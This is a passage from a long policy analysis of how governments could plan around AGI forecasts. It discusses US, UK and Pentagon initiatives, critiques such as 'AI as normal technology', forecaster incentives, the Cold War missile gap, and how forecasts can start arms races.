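| Where are defences against AI threats weakest? | Speed of response (59%), laws and regulations (48%), public-private coordination (38%) |

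Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider the practitioners' dates close to those of professional forecasters. But the two forecasts they use for comparison, the AI Futures Project's model and a Metaculus question about a weak form of AGI, are among the earliest. For a demanding definition of AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 and its superforecasters 2047. The practitioners' dates match one part of the forecasting community, and a planner should not treat them as independent confirmation.

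In the most quoted result, 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That includes anyone who gave the same figure for both, so it does not establish that most of them think the risk is too high, which the report suggests at one point.

The sample may also lean towards concern. The institute recruited through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and about a third of the 350 people it invited took part. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The survey is more useful for showing how widely opinions vary. Specialists who put the chance of losing control anywhere from 15% to 75% are unlikely to agree on a plan that depends on that number.

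Respondents agreed much more about specific prohibitions. About 96% said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A government can adopt a rule like that without predicting when AGI will arrive.

### From a proposed Manhattan Project to a Pentagon committee

The boldest official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission recommended that Congress fund a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. It described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

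The proposal makes sense if AGI is near and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage. If either assumption is wrong, the programme could be an expensive mistake. It could also make the danger worse, because publicly announcing a race might persuade China to start its own programme, and a Chinese spy who stole the resulting model would get the benefit of the American spending. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND study, recommends almost the opposite. It advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces.

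In December 2025 Congress ordered something much smaller than Manhattan Project. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the yearly defence law, told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the country's second-highest military officer lead it together. The committee must:

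- write a policy for adopting and controlling AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI;
- analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons;
- assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, and prepare options for defending against them;
- plan how people will be able to override AI systems.

This is close to what Sarma and colleagues recommend, because the law requires planning over several horizons without assuming a date. But as Lawfare points out, Congress did not define AGI. The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about what to do largely because they meant different things by AGI, and the committee could easily disagree for the same reason.

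Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met, although the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks had written to the Pentagon, urging it to take the committee seriously and asking for a briefing within 60 days (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its very senior members may hand the work to subordinates. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

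The committee expires at the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project estimates a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually everything will arrive by then, so on that forecast the committee could close just as its subject becomes urgent.

The Pentagon is moving faster to adopt AI than to assess it. Its January 2026 strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum gave officials 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that the armed forces and intelligence agencies could quickly obtain the most advanced models. The defence law that created the committee gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, by that last deadline they will be about twelve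 times as long as they are now.

### Trump's task force

President Donald Trump's position on AI changed in September 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. A week later he suggested creating an "AI Force". *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) quotes his promise to help AI as it grows but also to "be looking for BAD". On 29 September the White House released an executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

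On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead what was now called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, its job is to put the accord with six frontier developers into practice, and it may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no statutory authority. It can bring companies together, but it would need other powers to make a company submit a model for testing or delay a release.

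A task force costs little, starts quickly and commits the government to almost nothing, so under the cost-benefit rule even a small chance of averting a serious loss would justify it. For the same reasons, the president's decision to create one is weak evidence that he now believes the forecasts he had dismissed. He could also abolish it as quickly as he created it, whereas the law keeps the Pentagon committee in place until the end of 2027.

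The choice of leader creates a problem for threat assessment. One of the four is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton now also leads White House discussions of AI that extend to domestic technology and economic policy. The official who oversees the agencies' judgements about AI therefore helps decide the policy those judgements should inform. Clayton will see the classified evidence, but analysts may find it harder to report that a threat is larger or smaller than the policy assumes.

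### Burnham's proposed agreement

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, put more weight on loss of control. In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, he warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

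The G20 timetable fits the warning poorly. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so an agreement might not come until the end of 2027, and countries would then have to carry it out. The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely during 2027. Britain could put its own measures in place sooner, which would matter if the tipping point is near. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is defensible because the leading developers are American and Chinese, and a British law would have limited hold over them. The cabinet committee can start work immediately, and it could make someone responsible for the risk of a loss-of-control disaster, which Britain's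 risk register does not do.

### Assuming the worst

Matan Chorev and Joel Predd argued for planning on short timelines in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a July 2025 article in Foreign Affairs. Predd also co-wrote the Two Moonshots report. As Sarma and colleagues summarise their argument, national security officials routinely have to act without knowing where a technology is heading, so they need strategies that will hold up under uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing too late looks worse than preparing too early. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe. If it comes in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have bought testing laboratories and trained specialists earlier than necessary, but both will have been useful in the meantime.

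The argument is very persuasive for planning itself, because plans are cheap. In the water example, an emergency plan that cost £2 million and averted only 5% of the £5 billion loss would break even at a probability of 0.8%, compared with 10% for the new equipment. The plan would therefore be worth writing even for officials who think the danger ten times less likely than their colleagues do.

The case for acting early is weaker for expensive or restrictive measures. Sarma and colleagues list harms that are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. Rules written too early can favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers and hold back AI tools that defenders need. Bad rules can also prevent inventions, and nobody can count how many.

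They also warn that appealing to lopsided costs can justify almost any precaution. If the possible loss is £1 trillion and a £200 million measure would avert 40% of it, the break-even probability is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later epidemic survey, the middle half of forecasters gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a range that includes the break-even probability. For disasters of this size, the rule cannot determine whether the measure is worthwhile, and officials have to compare it with other uses of the £200 million.

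Acting on a wrong date is also politically damaging. If a government spends heavily because ministers have said that AGI will arrive in 2027, and it hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, fewer people will probably support the next warning, even if it is better founded.

The hardest problem with planning for the worst case is that there is more than one. Some players in Two Moonshots thought it was China reaching AGI first, and others thought it was losing control of the technology. The first fear is a reason to speed up development and the second is a reason to slow it down, so a government cannot choose between them just by assuming the worst. Assuming the worst gives clearer guidance on measures that help in both cases, such as protecting model weights from theft. A stolen model would strengthen a rival and would also run beyond the reach of its developer's safeguards.

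## Objections to reading capability forecasts as security threats

Planning for several dates protects a government if the forecast date is wrong, but not if treating the forecast as a warning of danger was itself the mistake. Critics argue that AI capabilities turn into power slowly, that today's methods will stall before they reach general expertise, that forecasters profit from their forecasts, and that talk of a decisive lead helps cause the race it describes.

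### Capability without power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will come slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect the effects to be large. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. After a laboratory invents a method, someone has to build a product around it, people have to start using the product, and organisations have to rearrange their work to suit it. A better model does little to speed up the later stages. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because a car that learns on real roads can kill people.

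The usual evidence that AI spreads faster than older technologies is weaker than it looks. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) notes that a year later it had apparently grown only to 200 million. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, but they show that use can lag far behind access.

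Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies similar reasoning to states. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how armed forces adopted electricity. Electricity changed communications, searchlights, submarines and the aiming of guns, but this took many decades, and countries with a strong electrical industry gained the most. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its weak industrial base kept it from making full use of electricity. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

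In testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, separated a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to spread inventions. He sorted the indicators in a 2020 global index into the two groups and averaged each country's world rankings:

| | Inventing | Spreading inventions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
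| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

An analyst who counted only breakthroughs would rate the two countries as nearly equal. Ding says that analysts overestimated Soviet science after the Second World War by counting this way. His testimony that Chinese language models were years behind, not months, is out of date, since by May 2026 the American government's own tests put the lag at about eight months. But his main argument does not depend on the size of that lag, and according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he still holds that implementation matters more than innovation.

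Armed forces are especially slow to adopt AI. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in models has almost no military value, because armies need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Most military AI needs an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or sensors. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most programmes get stuck between the prototype and a system that people trust in operations. He also thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest. Ukraine has adapted AI for drones during a war, which suggests that an army under enough pressure can adopt AI much faster than the history of electricity implies.

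All this is a good reason to doubt that a country will dominate its rivals soon after one of its companies builds powerful AI. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the threat from hackers and terrorists, and the critics largely accept this. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their original essay. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson later asked whether AI is normal. By their account, he agreed with them about jobs but not about danger. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

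On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Fuzzers, which find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download one, yet these programs have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for more of this kind of protection, especially in schools, hospitals and power grids. They expect restrictions on models to gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are close behind.

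The history of fuzzers is encouraging, but the defenders in that case were mostly software specialists. A hospital or a small public agency is the sort of organisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adopt technology slowly. If attackers can skip the slow stages of adoption and these defenders cannot, slow diffusion increases the danger. Slow diffusion is more reassuring for biological weapons, which still require materials, equipment and practical skills.

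The forecast of slow change is also conditional. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument would apply even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit, but admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is evidence of movement in that direction, though a doubling is not yet the kind of break he means. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right. Electricity took decades to change factories, but it could not do research on better generators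 in the way that AI could do research on better AI.

One of their predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, has held so far. In summer 2026, professional forecasters beat the AI systems, but the margin was too small to be statistically significant.

### Whether current methods can reach general expertise

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and writer, thinks neural networks have to work together with explicit rules and symbols. If either is right, the trends that forecasters extend should flatten before AI reaches expert level in most fields.

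One of LeCun's arguments concerns errors. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is:

P(right) = (1 − e)^n

One objection is that small errors compound, so models will fail at long tasks. If a model makes an error on 0.1% of tokens, its chance of making none is 37% over 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% over 10,000. The objection fails when a model can find and fix its mistakes. Suppose Claude had made one fatal error per million lines of the Riemann proof and had no way to go back. Its chance of completing 17 million lines would have been about one in 24 million. But Lean rejects a faulty step, so Claude could try again. The objection is stronger where mistakes aren't detected when they happen, as in a laboratory procedure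 that fails weeks later for no obvious reason.

LeCun also argues that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world works. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through sight, similar to all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison exaggerates how much a child learns from sight, because one moment looks much like the next and people born blind also grow up intelligent. Still, his conclusion roughly fits AI's record in 2026, which includes famous proofs but little evidence of independent laboratory work.

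The two men's specific predictions have a mixed record.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: a model trained only on text will never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it | Wrong; GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023 |
| LeCun, March 2025: language models retrieve answers but cannot invent solutions to new problems | Wrong in mathematics and theoretical computer science, if today's systems count as language models |
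| LeCun, March 2025: no "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two years | Not yet due; right so far on public evidence |
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about ability; partly right about reliability |
| Marcus, May 2022: AI will pass fewer than three of five tests by 2029 | Not yet due |

Marcus's five tests are to follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert user, and turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem comes close to passing the proof test, but it covered a single theorem and Marcus asked for arbitrary proofs. The Riemann proof is far longer than the 10,000 lines required in the coding test, but the user was a first-rate number theorist. There is no sign of an AI passing the cooking test.

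In a second bet, from December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks, including a Nobel-level scientific discovery and a Pulitzer-caliber book. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. In money terms, the bet favors Brundage only if the chance of success is above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). He may have wanted to make a public point, but few forecasters have staked so much on such a demanding test.

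Both critics have a reply to the results of 2026. LeCun's prediction was about scaling up language models, and companies have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. Marcus argued in 2025 that models which run code and call on other software are the hybrids he had recommended for years. A language model that works with Lean fits that description well, but the spanning tree algorithm fits it less easily, because GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas and people did the checking.

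A security agency assesses the systems that companies sell. If those systems can find flaws in protected networks, it makes no difference to the agency whether they use pure deep learning or a hybrid method. The objection matters more for longer forecasts. If companies need a new method to make AI competent in the physical world, nobody can predict from a trend in software tasks when it will be invented. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that is looking for such a method. It builds "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next.

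The disagreement about dates is also smaller than it appears from the argument. In October 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. That is earlier than the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, though the panel forecast a more precisely defined system. LeCun's estimate is therefore not a reason for officials to put off planning until the 2040s.

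### Forecasters with something to sell

Companies that predict powerful AI are also asking for money and favourable rules. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for faster AI research, which is a safety warning but also a reason to invest. In its White House submission, it asked for power stations for its industry and tighter limits on chips for its Chinese competitors. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. A government that believed both claims would have good reason to protect the leading companies.

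Forecasters who share this interest may agree without having reached their views independently. In *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, an article in a defence journal, Gettel (2026) lists forecasts of short timelines from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. He notes their commercial incentives but still sees a growing consensus. Agreement among four executives at three companies in the same business is weak evidence of a consensus. Legg's forecast is the hardest to explain by self-interest, because he gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and had published nearly the same date by 2011, when there was far less money in AI.

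An analyst can use Bayes' rule to estimate roughly how much to discount a forecast from an interested party. Suppose the analyst thinks a dangerous capability has a 20% chance of arriving within two years, or odds of one to four. The table uses invented figures for how often each source would predict the capability's arrival.

| Statement | Probability of the statement if the capability is coming | If it is not | Analyst's new estimate |
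|---|---|---|---|
| Company predicts it | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Company says it is not coming | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Forecaster with no stake predicts it | 60% | 15% | 50% |

In the top row, the analyst multiplies the odds of 0.25 by 1.5 (90 ÷ 60) to get 0.375, a probability of 27%. The company's forecast is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than the independent forecast. Its denial is strong evidence, because the company had a strong incentive to say the opposite.

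A company wants customers to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are under control, so it has reason to overstate their abilities and understate their dangers. Anthropic's public risk report in August gave a more reassuring account of how much AI was speeding up the company's progress than the private version did. An agency that discounted everything the company said as hype would have underestimated the speedup even further.

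The best reply to the charge that commercial self-interest drives forecasts of short timelines is the record of forecasters with less to gain. Benjamin Todd's review found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic about AI progress, while superforecasters and the public were too pessimistic by a larger margin. If commercial interest were the main source of short timelines, independent forecasts should have been more accurate, but on most of the questions Todd examined they were not. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that predictions of imminent superintelligence can't easily be dismissed as the work of charlatans, because many very well-informed people take them seriously, including some with impressive forecasting records.

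Some people have also made personal sacrifices to give their warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later dropped the condition.) *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) recalls the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Such sacrifices are good evidence that a warning is sincere, but a sincere warning can still be wrong.

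Sacrifices by companies are harder to interpret. Anthropic gave up sales when it limited Mythos to vetted organisations, but the decision also brought it much publicity. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, after it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. That expensive refusal shows that Anthropic does not always put government contracts first. But the dispute was about how the armed forces could use its models, so it is weak evidence of whether its forecasts are honest.

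Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company needs investors to believe that language models will fall short.

Hidden evidence is a more serious problem than motives, because outsiders can allow for a known bias but cannot check evidence that has been redacted. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and that several kinds of institution share the work so that it continues if the government or a funder changes. An independent body would still need the companies' data. METR got data from Anthropic only by agreement, and could not publish most of what it had found persuasive. Until governments can require access, they will have to choose between well-informed forecasters who depend on the companies' permission and independent forecasters who see less.

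### The missile gap

Even honest forecasts can exaggerate a threat. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union had tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to have 100 of these missiles ready in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962.

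In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of Soviet territory, the agencies estimated that there were 10 to 25 launchers. Later evidence indicated that about four missiles were in place. The forecast for 1961 was therefore at least 20 times too high, and perhaps more than 100 times too high.

Several mistakes reinforced one another. The agencies had estimated what Soviet factories could build, and many readers took this as a prediction of what the factories would build. The first Soviet missile was clumsy and expensive, so Moscow chose to wait for a better one. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so nobody could rule out missiles elsewhere. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile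 gap in 1960, and President Eisenhower could not fully rebut him without revealing secret intelligence.

The United States was ahead all along. It later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of the false alarm. Historians cite the American lead as one reason for Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and for the huge Soviet build-up that followed.

AI forecasts can lead to some of the same mistakes. Anthropic's "could emerge" in one sentence became "will be built" in another, and a claim about what a Chinese laboratory is able to do can easily become a claim about what Beijing has decided. But today's analysts can download and test DeepSeek's best open-weight model, whereas American analysts in 1958 had no Soviet missile to examine. The remaining uncertainty is about models that China keeps private. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief,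 says these models mean the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

### Forecasts that start races

In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", as Sinha reports. Critics worry that this kind of forecast can make itself come true. A simple model with invented costs shows how. Racing costs a country 2 units whatever its rival does, in money and in a higher risk of accidents. Holding back costs nothing if the rival also holds back, but 10 units if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival races, racing is the better choice when:

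10 × p > 2, or p > 20%

If both countries put p at 10%, both hold back. If a widely believed forecast persuades both that p is 30%, both race, each ends up 2 units worse off, and the forecast looks accurate.

A race can also begin without any new belief about the rival's plans. If leaders come to believe that they would lose 40 units by finishing second, rather than 10, racing is the better choice whenever p is above 5%, so two countries that had been holding back with p at 10% would both start. The claim that the winner takes everything is therefore more dangerous than a forecast of when a capability will exist, and the evidence for it is thinner. It is true only if a lead lasts long enough to matter and the leader can turn it into power before others catch up. Ding's work gives good reason to doubt the second condition.

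It is also unclear whether the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI, not to achieve AGI. American intelligence agencies say that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is compatible with Chan's view, since a country could lead in factories, drones and exports without trying to build a superintelligence. If Chan is right, an American crash programme to build AGI might lead China to start pursuing it too. But China's leaders could change their goal without announcing it, so an analyst should treat his account only as a description of current policy.

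The competition also has causes other than forecasts. China set its 2030 target in 2017, years before ChatGPT, and American companies would compete for customers even if nobody had mentioned AGI. Warnings can also lead to cooperation. In May, according to The Cipher Brief, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. Governments that fear the same third party can be expected to cooperate in this way. Bessent credited the talks to America's lead, which is an argument for staying ahead.

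Intelligence agencies have also underestimated threats. On 20 September 1949 the CIA wrote that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks before. An agency that corrects for one error can easily make the opposite one, and American estimates of Soviet missiles became too low after the missile gap proved false. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that Soviet leaders had given up trying to match American numbers, but by about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States.

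Withholding a forecast can also influence events. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret because someone was trying to build a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If American laboratories or agencies suddenly stopped discussing powerful AI, analysts in Beijing would probably draw a similar conclusion.
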